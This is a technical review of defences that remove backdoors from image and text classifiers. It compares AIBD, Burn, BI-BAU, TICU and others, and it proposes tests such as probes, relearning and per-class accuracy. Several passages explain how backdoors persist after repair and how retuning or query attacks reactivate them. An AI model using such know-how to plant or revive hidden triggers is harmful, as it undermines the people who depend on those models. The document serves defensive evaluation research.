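Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested more than a dozen of the methods themselves, including AIBD. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and four network types, AIBD produced these results:

| Poisoning rate | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 17.4% |
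| 20% | 3.1% | 23.1% |

Without a defence or an attack, the four networks had accuracies between 72% and 91%. AIBD reduced their accuracy to barely above the 1% expected from random guessing. The ASR of zero at low poisoning rates is therefore not evidence that the defence works. The higher ASRs may also reflect the collapse in accuracy. At 20% poison, the target class has about 10,000 training labels and every other class has about 400, so a network that has learned little else may often guess the target.

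Relabelling is unlikely to be the whole cause. AIBD flags at most 20% of the images, and even at 18% the networks in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments stayed at least about 76% accurate. Their search should also have rejected a model with 3% accuracy, since it accepts only models about as accurate as the infected one, but the printed algorithm doesn't define what happens if no value of q passes.

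Abad and colleagues used the default settings of each method's released code and acknowledge that this probably understated how well several defences work. Settings chosen for CIFAR-10 may have failed on CIFAR-100. The result is weak evidence against label correction itself, but a developer who ran the released code unchanged on a similar dataset could get a useless model. AIBD was also one of three methods that did not finish within ten hours in some tests.

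A defence can thus achieve a low ASR by destroying the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with an earlier implementation of Adversarial Neuron Pruning. It reduced some image classifiers to 10% accuracy, but their success criterion still counted the backdoors as removed. They now also require a repaired image classifier to stay within 20 percentage points of its accuracy before the repair. AIBD would fail this test at every poisoning rate in the table.

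### Weaknesses that AIBD and Burn share with other defences

Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the defences they surveyed relied on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. AIBD and Burn have no published results at that scale. Burn's use of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet improves on CIFAR-10 alone, but is hard to assess without printed numbers.

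The survey also criticises the reliance on old attacks that use false labels. This criticism applies to both AIBD and Burn, although one of Burn's seven attacks is clean-label. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a broader selection of ten attacks. Four of the ten are clean-label, and four of the ten appeared between 2023 and 2025.

About 58% of the surveyed defences considered an attacker who knows how the defence works, and about 5% reported running time. The main papers on AIBD and Burn do neither. Running time matters for AIBD because it attacks every training image and may then train up to ten times.

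AIBD does better on the recommendation to report how the defence affects unpoisoned data. Most of the surveyed papers don't discuss this, and neither does Burn's paper.

### Checks that a user can run

Developers can't measure the ASR of a trigger they don't know, but they can plant one of their own. They add a pattern to some of the training images, label those images as one class, run the entire repair and measure the ASR for that pattern. This tests the method on their own data and network, but it can't prove that the repair also works on the attacker's trigger, which may be harder to find.

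They should repeat the test with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports an ASR of 16.51 ± 22.55% for CBD against Blend. Three runs at 0.6%, 0.6% and 48.4% would give almost exactly that mean and spread, so a single run could easily have looked like a complete success. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half.

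If a repair fails in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, five runs have a 33% chance and ten have an 11% chance. Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs, but AIBD's ASR was below 1% in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset. If those were independent runs with the same risk of failure, twelve successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

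*Lite-BD* (2026) reports a useful third measurement alongside ACC and ASR, poisoned accuracy, which it defines as the share of triggered images that the defended model classifies correctly. If the target class is airplane, a model that classifies every stamped horse as a deer has an ASR of zero on horses, but its poisoned accuracy on them is also zero. This is a concern for AIBD because many of its adversarial labels are wrong. Neither AIBD's nor Burn's paper reports poisoned accuracy, so their low ASRs don't show whether triggered images get the right class.

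The test should also include versions of the trigger that were absent from training, such as a larger, brighter or shifted square, because an attacker can change the trigger when using the model. Suppose a repaired model scores a clean horse image 6 for horse and 1 for airplane, and the original square still adds 4 to the airplane score. The model predicts "horse" by 6 to 5, so the ASR doesn't reflect the square's remaining effect. If a larger square adds 6, the prediction becomes "airplane" by 7 to 6.

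Developers who compress a model before using it should measure the ASR again after compression. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until someone stores the weights at lower precision or prunes part of the network. An attacker who controls only the training data would probably find such a backdoor hard to plant. But compression changes the weights, which could also tip the 6-to-5 decision in the example.

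Finally, the developer should run the same repair on data without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing a defended model with an otherwise identical model trained on unpoisoned data, because some of the accuracy loss may be unrelated to removing a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, AIBD lowered accuracy by 1.83 points on average across the six attacks and by 1.02 points on unpoisoned data, so more than half of the loss may come from the procedure itself.

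## Whether the trigger survives in the representation

A low attack success rate (ASR) means that the trigger no longer decides the predicted class. Inside the repaired network, three things could have happened:

- The network no longer encodes the trigger, so its representation of a stamped horse has no trace of the white square.
- It encodes the square but gives it no weight in the class scores.
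- It still uses the square to raise the airplane score, but too weakly to change the prediction.

If the model still has a square detector, further training could bring the backdoor back just by reconnecting that detector to the airplane score.

### A network with two features

Suppose a network chooses between airplane and horse using two features. The object feature s is +1 for an airplane and −1 for a horse. The trigger feature is u·m, where m is 1 if the image has the square and 0 otherwise, and u is the strength of the square detector. The network answers "airplane" when the score z is positive:

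z = 5s + b·u·m

Here b is the trigger feature's output weight. In the infected model, u is 5 and b is 3, so the square adds 5 × 3 = 15 to the score, and a horse image stamped with it scores 10.

The defender now relabels the stamped horse "horse" and retrains, with the object weight fixed at 5 for simplicity. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The gradients for the two trigger weights are

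∂L/∂b = g·u and ∂L/∂u = g·b

Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so the corrections to the detector shrink as b approaches zero and stop at b = 0. With small steps, u² − b² stays constant at its starting value of 25 − 9 = 16, so u has fallen from 5 to 4 when b reaches zero. The network no longer uses the square, but the detector's weight is still four fifths of its original value.

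More training on relabelled images wouldn't remove the rest of the detector, because u² always equals 16 + b², so u can't fall below 4. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, would slowly reduce u further. If the starting values were swapped (u = 3, b = 5), the detector would reach zero and b would stop at 4. Relabelling can therefore remove the detector or leave it, depending on how the infected model divided the shortcut between the two weights.

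| State of the network | u | b | Square adds | Score of a stamped horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Square not encoded | 0 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Encoded but unused | 4 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Used too weakly | 4.12 | 1 | 4.12 | −0.88 |
| Used against "airplane" | 4.12 | −1 | −4.12 | −9.12 |

The ASR on horses is 100% in the first row and zero in all the others.

AIBD's unusually low ASR on CIFAR-10 suggests that training has pushed b past zero, as in the last row. If so, AIBD's repaired models still encode the trigger, because a network must detect a pattern to count it as evidence against a class.

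### What AIBD and Burn show about features

Su and colleagues used the infected model when they perturbed a poisoned image and its cosine similarity to the clean version rose from 0.52 to 0.88. The rise shows that the infected network can still compute something close to a horse's representation when a perturbation has weakened the square. It doesn't predict how the repaired network will represent an unperturbed stamped horse, because a repair changes the weights instead of the image. Su and colleagues also don't state how many images the two values cover.

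Yin and colleagues use t-SNE, which plots representations in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. The poisoned images form one cluster before the perturbation and separate by true class afterwards. According to the caption, both plots show representations from the infected model, so they too describe the starting point of the repair. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable, so the plots are a poor way to judge how much of the trigger is left.

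Neither paper shows the repaired model's features. Burn's prediction divergence compares only the outputs of the infected and partly repaired models. Yin and colleagues infer from an ASR of 0.00% against three attacks on traffic signs that AIBD can completely remove the effects of the poisoned samples. That doesn't follow, because four different states in the table above have an ASR of zero.

### Tests for the repaired model

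The tests below require the trigger, so they suit researchers and developers who planted the backdoor themselves. They also require a clean model with the same architecture and training but no poisoned samples, because a white square covers some pixels and so changes the representation in any network. A network without a backdoor can react strongly to a pattern, as the clean CLIP model did when it output "television" for a reconstructed trigger.

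**Similarity with and without the trigger.** Write h(x) for the representation of an image and x + Δ for the same image with the trigger. The measure is the average of

cos( h(x), h(x + Δ) )

over many test images. If it is clearly lower than in the clean model, the trigger still moves the representation more than it should. A high value is weaker evidence. Suppose the representation of a horse has length 10 and the square adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine is then 10/√101, or 0.995, which looks like a complete repair. But if the last layer gives that component a weight of 6 in favour of airplane over horse, the square still overturns a five-point lead for "horse".

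To use a **linear probe**, the tester freezes the network, computes representations for, say, 1,000 stamped and 1,000 unstamped images, and trains a simple classifier σ(v·h + c) to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy on new images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, shows whether the representation contains the trigger in a form that a single layer could read.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the trigger. In the example, it would succeed equally well at b = 0 and b = 1. It might also succeed on the clean model, since ordinary training doesn't force a network to discard a visible square. A failed probe doesn't rule out that the network encodes the trigger non-linearly or only in earlier layers. In Gu and colleagues' reused road-sign network, the neurons below the new upper layers still responded to the trigger, so a tester should probe several layers.

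The tester can distinguish an unused trigger from one that has only a weak effect by measuring how much adding the trigger changes the target class's score, and comparing that change with the clean model's. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) uses a related measure that covers all classes at once, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the predicted probabilities with and without the trigger. The total variation between the two predictions is at most √(D/2), so if D is 0.02 for an image, adding the trigger can't change any class's probability by more than ten percentage points. This guarantee covers only the trigger and images tested.

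**Relearning.** The tester fine-tunes the repaired model on a few poisoned samples with the attacker's label and records how quickly the ASR rises. In the two-feature network, these samples are stamped horses labelled "airplane". With a learning rate of 0.1, the network that encodes the square without using it (u = 4, b = 0) takes four steps before it again classifies a stamped horse as an airplane. A clean network with u and b both at 0.1 takes 34 steps.

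However, the network that no longer encodes the square (u = 0, b = 4) also needs only four steps, because the two weights have symmetrical roles. Fast relearning therefore shows that part of the shortcut remains, but not that the representation contains the trigger. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, since a repair might make a model resistant to new shortcuts without removing the old one.

### How quickly repaired models relearn a backdoor

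Min, Qin and colleagues used relearning as an attack in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). Their Retuning Attack fine-tunes a repaired model for a few epochs on a dataset with a small number of poisoned samples. A second attack, which needs no access to the weights, sends images to the model and uses its answers to build a perturbation for each image that reactivates the backdoor.

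*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* applies both attacks to repaired ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The repairs had 5% of the training data, all of it clean. The averages cover ten backdoor attacks, in percent:

| Repair | ACC | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | ASR under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBU | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
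| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| RNP | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 | 44.84 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |

ANP and RNP prune suspicious neurons. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger, and PAM, the repair method proposed by Min and colleagues, relies on those reconstructions. SAU and BI-BAU train on adversarial examples. None of these six methods relabels suspect training samples, because the defender in this setting doesn't have the poisoned dataset. IBU is an idealised reference with access to real triggered images.

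The problem is clearest with SAU, which reduced the ASR of BadNets to 3.00% and WaNet to 1.80%, but retuning raised them to 96.90% and 96.10%. The paper's introduction says that the ASR after retuning is above 80% "in most cases" for BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. In the detailed results, this is true of only 12 of the 30 combinations of repair and attack, although the average ASRs are still high enough to be a concern.

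The paper also reports that clean models resist retuning under the same settings, but its detailed table has no row for them. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of a 10% or 12% ASR comes from an old backdoor and how much from a new one.

### The closest case to label correction

IBU fine-tunes the infected model on real triggered images and a small set of clean ones. The description of the method doesn't specify labels for the triggered images, but the obvious choice is their correct labels. If IBU used those, it would resemble Burn with a perfect search and perfect labels.

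Its results are encouraging for eight of the ten attacks, where retuning raised the ASR to at most 2.60%. But retuning raised the ASR from 0.00% to 26.10% for ISSBA, which Su and colleagues call SSBA, and from 2.60% to 70.80% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers. Even training on the real trigger can therefore leave a backdoor that returns quickly.

The same retuning raised Refool's ASR only to 11.60% after BI-BAU, so Refool isn't simply easy to learn on this network. More likely, IBU left part of the Refool shortcut in place, though BI-BAU's adversarial training may also make its models slower to learn any new trigger.

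BI-BAU doesn't relabel suspect samples, but its theory is relevant to label correction. The theory approximates the network as linear in its weights to work out which training data would remove the backdoor without affecting the ordinary task. The data should be images that the infected model assigns to the target class and a clean model assigns to their true class, labeled with the true class. BI-BAU has to create such images by perturbing clean ones. A poisoned image of a horse already has both properties, so a defender who finds it only has to label it "horse". Images that AIBD and Burn label incorrectly don't meet these requirements, and neither do clean images that their searches flag by mistake.

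The same theory defines unlearning as complete when the repaired model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered images. This is stricter than requiring a low ASR, since it rules out a trigger that still has a weak effect. But a network could meet this definition and still encode the trigger, as long as the trigger doesn't affect its outputs.

An experiment with parts of BI-BAU removed shows how much the choice of training images matters. The averages below cover BadNets, Refool, ISSBA and IAD, the attack called Dynamic in most of the tests above:

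| Training | ACC | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.12 | 5.32 | 65.67 |
| With terms that protect accuracy | 87.08 | 10.15 | 74.62 |
| With terms that target the backdoor | 80.82 | 3.00 | 6.82 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.16 | 1.60 | 5.50 |

The terms that target the backdoor make each perturbation move the image's representation in the direction associated with the backdoor, and they steer the weight changes in a similar way. These terms lowered the ASR before retuning by only about two points, but they lowered the ASR after retuning by almost 59. In the run with only the accuracy terms, ISSBA had an ASR of 0.00% after the repair, and a developer who measured only that would have considered the repair perfect, but the ASR was 98.90% after retuning.

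BI-BAU lowered accuracy from 90.32% to 84.18% over the ten attacks, and its resistance doesn't extend to every network. On a vision transformer taken from CLIP, the version that doesn't need to know the target class reduced the ASR of BadNets to 3.30%, but retuning raised it again to 54.98%.

A direct test of AIBD or Burn would apply the same retuning to the repaired model, a clean model, and a model repaired with the true labels of the same suspect samples. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report such a test.

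### When the internal measure and the attack disagree

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* also measures the activations directly, using the Backdoor Existence Coefficient by Zhu and colleagues. The coefficient estimates how similar a repaired model's backdoor-related activations are to those of the infected model, across several layers. It can be negative, so the paper applies the sigmoid function to get a score between 0 and 1. A lower score is supposed to mean that less of the backdoor is left.

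The study presents these scores as strong support for the retuning results. For BI-BAU the two do agree, but for other repairs they often don't:

| Repair | BadNets, activation score | BadNets, ASR after retuning | WaNet, activation score | WaNet, ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.617 | 3.60% | 0.585 | 6.90% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.164 | 88.60% | 0.219 | 97.70% |
| SAU | 0.173 | 96.90% | 0.177 | 96.10% |
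| BI-BAU | 0.150 | 3.60% | 0.176 | 12.80% |

On WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same activation score, but retuning restored the backdoor almost completely in one and barely at all in the other. ANP has by far the highest scores of the four defenses, yet retuning restored little of the backdoor in its models on either attack.

The two-feature network offers a possible explanation for SAU, which may remove the detector but leave a large output weight. The activations would then look clean, but the network would still relearn the backdoor quickly. ANP is harder to explain, but pruning may leave most of the activations in place while cutting a connection that a few epochs of retuning can't replace. The scores and the ASRs may also come from different runs, since ANP's accuracy on BadNets differs slightly between the study's two sets of results.

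The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. The sigmoid turns a coefficient of zero into 0.5, so a score of 0.15 means the original coefficient was about −1.7. The scores can rank repairs, but a low score doesn't show what fraction of the backdoor is gone. So a good activation score alone would be weak evidence that the backdoor can't return after a relabelling defence.

### Repairs that work on the weights or on pairs of inputs

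*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, the CLIP study, also works without relabelling samples. It estimates the weight change that planted the backdoor and subtracts it. In the two-feature network, an exact subtraction would return both u and b to their clean values, whereas relabelling constrains only their product. This is a reason to expect subtraction to repair the model more thoroughly if the estimate is accurate.

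Chapagain and colleagues try to make the representation itself indifferent to the trigger. Their method, TICU, repairs text classifiers, where the trigger may be a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. It finds suspect texts by clustering and estimates the trigger from them, but doesn't relabel them. Instead, it inserts the estimated trigger into clean texts and trains on the resulting pairs. The loss is

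L = L_clean + 1.0 · L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · L_reg

- L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean texts.
- L_pred is the divergence between the predictions for the two texts in a pair, summed over both directions.
- L_rep is 1 minus the cosine similarity between their representations.
- L_reg penalises weights for moving away from their values in the infected model.

In Chapagain and colleagues' study, one repair appears to have reversed the trigger's effect. They tested a rival method, NPO, on a LLaMA-2 model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with sentence structure as the trigger. After the repair, the model assigned only 5.96% of triggered reviews from the other class to the attacker's class, compared with 19.96% for TICU. This measure is equivalent to the ASR. But the NPO model's accuracy on all triggered reviews was 66.89%, about 12 points below that of a model trained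 only on clean data, while TICU came within 0.36 points of the clean model. The two classes are about equally common in the test set, so NPO's figures imply that its model recognised only about 40% of the triggered reviews that belonged to the attacker's class. The trigger was now pushing reviews into the opposite class, although NPO's results varied widely over three runs.

To check AIBD's very low ASR, a tester could stamp the square on real airplanes, which most ASR calculations leave out, and see whether the repaired model still recognises them.

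In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, TICU's accuracy on triggered texts was closer to the clean model's than the best rival method's was. The evidence about its representations is much weaker. The prediction term of the loss fell rapidly in the first few epochs while the representation term stayed stable, which Chapagain and colleagues interpret as a sign of controlled updates. The stability could also mean that the representations were already similar, or that training never brought them closer. Removing the representation term usually made the repair worse, but by less than removing the prediction term did. Removing L_reg, the term that keeps the weights near those of the infected model, did the most harm. A repair that depends on staying close to the infected weights could easily leave the trigger's detector in place, and Chapagain and colleagues ran neither a probe nor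 a relearning test to check for it.

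## What the new labels do to the real classes

Label correction also adds wrong labels, each of which can teach the network something false about a real class. The clearest examples are clean images flagged by mistake, because an adversarial label is always wrong when the model's first prediction was right. Improving the perturbation can't give these images correct labels, but better detection reduces their number.

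Clean images that the model already misclassified are an exception. They should be rare among the suspects, because AIBD and Burn flag images whose predictions are hard to change, and wrong predictions on correctly labelled training images are seldom that hard to change.

### Counting the wrong labels

Before the repair, the running case has 5,000 wrong labels, all of them "airplane". At its average detection rates, AIBD relabels 4,918 of these images, misses 82, and gives wrong labels to about 608 clean images. If only 40% of the adversarial labels on poisoned images are right, 2,951 of the relabeled images are still wrong, and the total is about 3,641 wrong labels. The table compares this with other treatments of the same suspects. The 87% row uses the rough upper limit set by the infected model's accuracy.

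| Treatment | Wrong labels | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 10.0% |
| Random labels | 5,055 | 10.1% |
| Adversarial labels, 40% right | 3,641 | 7.3% |
| Adversarial labels, 87% right | 1,329 | 2.7% |
| Deletion | 82 | 0.2% |

Adversarial labels reduce the total number of wrong labels as long as they are correct for more than about 12% of poisoned images. Deleting the suspect images leaves far fewer wrong labels, but it also shrinks the training set by 5,526 images.

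The total is only a rough guide to the harm. Before the repair, every wrong label belongs to an image with the white square, so the network can fit all of them by detecting the square, without changing how it recognises horses. The 608 clean images have no square, so the network can fit their new labels only by memorising individual images or moving the boundary between real classes.

Stamped images with a wrong new label are an intermediate case. If the network still detects the square, it can treat stamped cats labelled "dog" as a separate group, but otherwise they are just cats with the wrong label. A repair that removes the trigger more thoroughly may therefore let more of its own labelling errors affect the real classes.

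### Errors between similar classes

Research on label noise usually distinguishes uniform noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, from class-dependent noise, in which some wrong classes are more likely than others. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the extreme form of class-dependent noise, in which the wrong label is always one particular class close to the true one.

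Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated how much of each an ideal classifier can tolerate. Suppose a share ε of all cat images has a wrong label. The classifier goes on answering "cat" while "cat" is still the most common label for such images. With c classes and evenly spread errors, that requires

1 − ε > ε / (c − 1), or ε < (c − 1) / c

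For ten classes, the limit is 90%. If all the errors go to "dog", the condition becomes 1 − ε > ε, and the limit falls to 50%. If the errors are divided equally among s classes, the limit is s / (s + 1). *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves the same 90% and 50% limits for a class of noise-tolerant loss functions.

Oyen and colleagues also tested class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, moving labels between classes whose images look alike. The table gives clean accuracy for CleanLab, a method that removes doubtful labels before training.

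| Share of wrong labels | Errors go to one class | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.41% | 88.89% | 88.87% |
| 40% | 83.39% | 86.27% | 86.66% |
| 60% | 21.74% | 73.06% | 81.73% |
| 80% | 4.51% | 7.96% | 50.69% |

The pattern of errors matters a lot when 60% of the labels are wrong but hardly at all when 20% are. Other methods were more sensitive to the pattern. With symmetric cross-entropy, a noise-tolerant loss, and 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 84.23% when the errors went to five classes and 57.42% when they went to one.

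*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites Oyen and colleagues for a loss of up to about 20% in accuracy at 20% class-dependent noise. That figure can't describe their CIFAR-10 results, where all four methods they compared stayed above 86% accuracy and so lost less than 14 points.

AIBD's errors in the running case are well below these levels. Of the 5,000 horses in the training set, about 328 stamped ones would get a wrong adversarial label, nine would keep the label "airplane", and roughly 61 clean ones would get a wrong label if false positives are spread evenly. In total, 8% of the horses would be mislabelled. Even if nearly all of the wrong labels were "deer", the network should still recognise most horses.

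Among stamped horses alone, the share labelled "deer" could exceed the 50% limit. About 219 have the label "horse" and up to 328 could have the label "deer", which is 60% of the stamped horses that AIBD catches. A network that treats them as a separate group could learn to classify any horse with the square as a deer, and the attack success rate (ASR) would not reveal it.

### Relabelling the images the model knows best

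Under both noise models, every image of a class is equally likely to get a wrong label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues that real labelling errors often depend on the image itself, and writes the probability of a noisy label ỹ as P(ỹ | x, y), where x is the image and y its true class. Adversarial labels fit this description because the infected model's scores determine which images get new labels and what those labels are.

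Oyen and colleagues worked out which errors of this kind do the most damage. For each image, they divide the probability of the true class by that of the most likely wrong class. The most damaging noise relabels the images with the highest ratios, giving each the label of its most likely wrong class. These errors can create a new boundary deep inside a class, whereas errors near the existing boundary affect images that were already ambiguous.

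AIBD and Burn do something very similar to clean images. They flag the ones farthest from the boundary and give them the label of a nearby wrong class. Both methods take suspects from the top of a ranking, so every clean image above the cut-off gets a new label, and few correctly labelled images may remain in that part of the class.

In Oyen and colleagues' experiments, the worst-case noise significantly lowered accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. But they tested it only on synthetic data in two or five dimensions, with 100 training points per class and a very small network. In five dimensions, its extra harm seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. AIBD's 608 false positives are also only 1.35% of the clean images. The result explains why such errors could do more harm than you would expect from their number, but it doesn't predict how many points they would take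 off accuracy on photographs.

*Boundary Unlearning* (2023) uses the same kind of label deliberately, to make a network forget a whole class. Its Boundary Shrink method runs an adversarial attack on every image of that class to find the nearest wrong label, then fine-tunes the network on the images with those labels. The paper reports that the network forgets the class with little loss of performance on the others. If the result carries over to backdoor removal, wrong adversarial labels mainly damage the class the images belong to, and do less damage to the class the labels name.

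The classes of the false positives would then matter. If all 608 were airplanes, 12% of the clean airplanes would get wrong labels. Airplanes, the target class, could well be over-represented, because an infected model has learned to give "airplane" very high scores. Zhao and Wressnegger also found that clean images of the target class were hard to separate from poisoned ones. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report the classes of their false positives.

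### Accuracy as the number of new labels grows

AIBD's search for q, the share of images to flag, also tests the effect of wrong labels. The table estimates how many labels are wrong at five of the six values of q that Yin and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The estimates assume that the images are ranked perfectly and that the adversarial labels are right for 40% of the poisoned images.

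| q | Clean images relabelled | Poisoned images with a wrong new label | Poisoned images missed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| 14% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 8% | 0 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 3,400 |

Accuracy fell only when q was above 10%. Lowering q from 10% to 8% added about 400 wrong labels without reducing accuracy, but all the wrong labels were still on stamped images. This supports the view that wrong labels on clean images cause most of the loss in accuracy.

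The experiment lasted only five epochs, so it doesn't show the effect of longer training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) changed 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to another class, such as from cat to dog. After 40 epochs, the network predicted 99.3% to 100% of the wrong labels it had trained on. Longer retraining could therefore turn a mild bias into memorised errors.

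At a poisoning rate of 20%, AIBD's accuracy fell somewhat, which Yin and colleagues attribute to poisoned samples that the search missed. Wrong new labels are another possible cause. Even if the search had found all 10,000 poisoned images, relabeling them with 40% accuracy would leave 6,000 mislabeled, or 12% of the dataset.

The runs on unpoisoned data show the effect of false positives alone, because every suspect is clean. On CIFAR-10, where AIBD relabels at least 1,000 images, accuracy fell from 88.28% to 87.26%. On GTSRB it rose slightly, from 96.18% to 96.40%. Wrong labels on a few percent of clean images therefore seem to affect average accuracy only slightly. But AIBD's search accepts a value of q only if accuracy stays close to that of the infected model, so average accuracy is the measure least likely to show damage from the relabeling.

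Su and colleagues varied the number of relabelled and trusted images in Burn, using BadNets on CIFAR-100. The first two columns give these numbers for the last round of fine-tuning.

| Relabelled | Trusted | Relabelled share | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,500 | 9.1% | 65.55% | 5.78% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 9.1% | 66.55% | 1.80% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 16.7% | 64.42% | 2.52% |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 28.6% | 62.78% | 2.28% |
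| 500 | 1,250 | 28.6% | 61.86% | 5.78% |

Clean accuracy (ACC) falls as the relabelled share rises, whether the change comes from more relabelled images or fewer trusted ones. Doubling the number of both relabelled and trusted images, which kept the share at 9.1%, improved both accuracy and the ASR. A defender who wants to relabel more images should therefore add trusted images as well.

The ablation doesn't show whether the accuracy loss comes from clean images flagged by mistake, poisoned images given the wrong new label, or fine-tuning on fewer ordinary images. It covers only one attack, without repeated runs. Two settings have the same ASR of 5.78%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

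### Measuring each class

Overall accuracy (ACC) can hide damage to single classes. AIBD's average loss on CIFAR-10 is 1.83 points, but if only cats and dogs were affected, the loss would average about nine points in those two classes. Gains in one class can also offset losses in another. If a repaired model recognised 80 fewer cats and 50 more dogs, ACC would fall by 0.3 points. Accuracy per class, the share of each class's test images that the model classifies correctly, would show both changes. On CIFAR-10, its average over the classes equals ACC.

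In a confusion matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the share of images of class i that the model assigns to class j, so the diagonal contains the accuracy of each class. Yin and colleagues already plot a similar matrix of the true classes of poisoned images against their adversarial labels. A tester could compare it with the change in the model's confusion matrix during the repair. If many poisoned cat images received the label "dog" and the repaired model also mistook more clean cat images for dogs than before, that would be good evidence that the new labels caused the damage.

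The representation can deteriorate before accuracy does. One measure is the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter:

R = B / W

- B is the average squared distance from each class's mean representation to the overall mean.
- W is the average squared distance from each image's representation to the mean of its own class.

If two classes lie along a single line with means at −5 and +5, and each has a standard deviation of 1, then B is 25, W is 1 and R is 25. If a repair moves the means to −3 and +3, R falls to 9, but accuracy on normally distributed images falls only from almost 100% to 99.87%. The classes are now much closer together, so a blurred or unusual image is more likely to cross the boundary.

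Agreement among nearest neighbours measures the same structure locally. For each test image, the tester finds the ten test images with the most similar representations and calculates the fraction that have the same true class. A cat image whose neighbours are six cats and four dogs scores 0.6. The average score for each class shows which classes have started to mix, even where the mean representations of the classes haven't moved.

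*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) tested methods that make CIFAR-10 models forget one class. It measured accuracy on the remaining test images whose representations were closest to that class, taking the nearest 2%, 5% and 10%. Several methods kept high overall accuracy but did noticeably worse on these images. A tester of AIBD could start by checking the images nearest to "airplane" in the same way, then repeat the check for any class that lost many of its labels.

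### Class structure in infected and repaired models

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, applied measures of class structure to infected models. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when a network goes on training after it already fits all its training data. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out evenly. The study uses two measures that bear on damage to the classes:

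- NC1 compares within-class with between-class scatter. It works like R turned upside down, so a lower value is better.
- NC4 is the share of images for which the network's prediction differs from the class with the nearest mean, averaged over the classes.

On GTSRB, poisoning 10% of the data raised NC1 from 0.157 to 2.254 and NC4 from zero to 6.9%. On CIFAR-10, neither measure differed significantly between clean and infected models. According to the paper's text, NC1 was also much worse for infected models on CIFAR-100, but in its table NC1 was slightly better at 5% poison (0.883) than without poison (0.892).

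Part of the increase on GTSRB may come from how the study groups the images. It counts poisoned images as members of the target class, so that class contains stamped signs of every kind. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives an example where the trigger moved representations towards the target class's mean, where the triggered images were less scattered than the clean classes. A target class made up of a clean group and a triggered group like this could have a high NC1 even if the clean images were as well organised as before. Relabelling would then change NC1 just by moving images from one class to another. A tester can avoid this by computing the measures on clean test images, grouped by their true classes, and comparing the results with those of a clean model.

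Gu, Javidi and colleagues also repair models, by replacing the last layer's weights with fixed, evenly spaced ones and fine-tuning the rest on clean data. In one test on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 88.95% to 91.77% and lowered the ASR of BadNets from 95.06% to 2.85%. But they report only accuracy and ASR for the repaired models, so it is unclear whether the class structure recovered.

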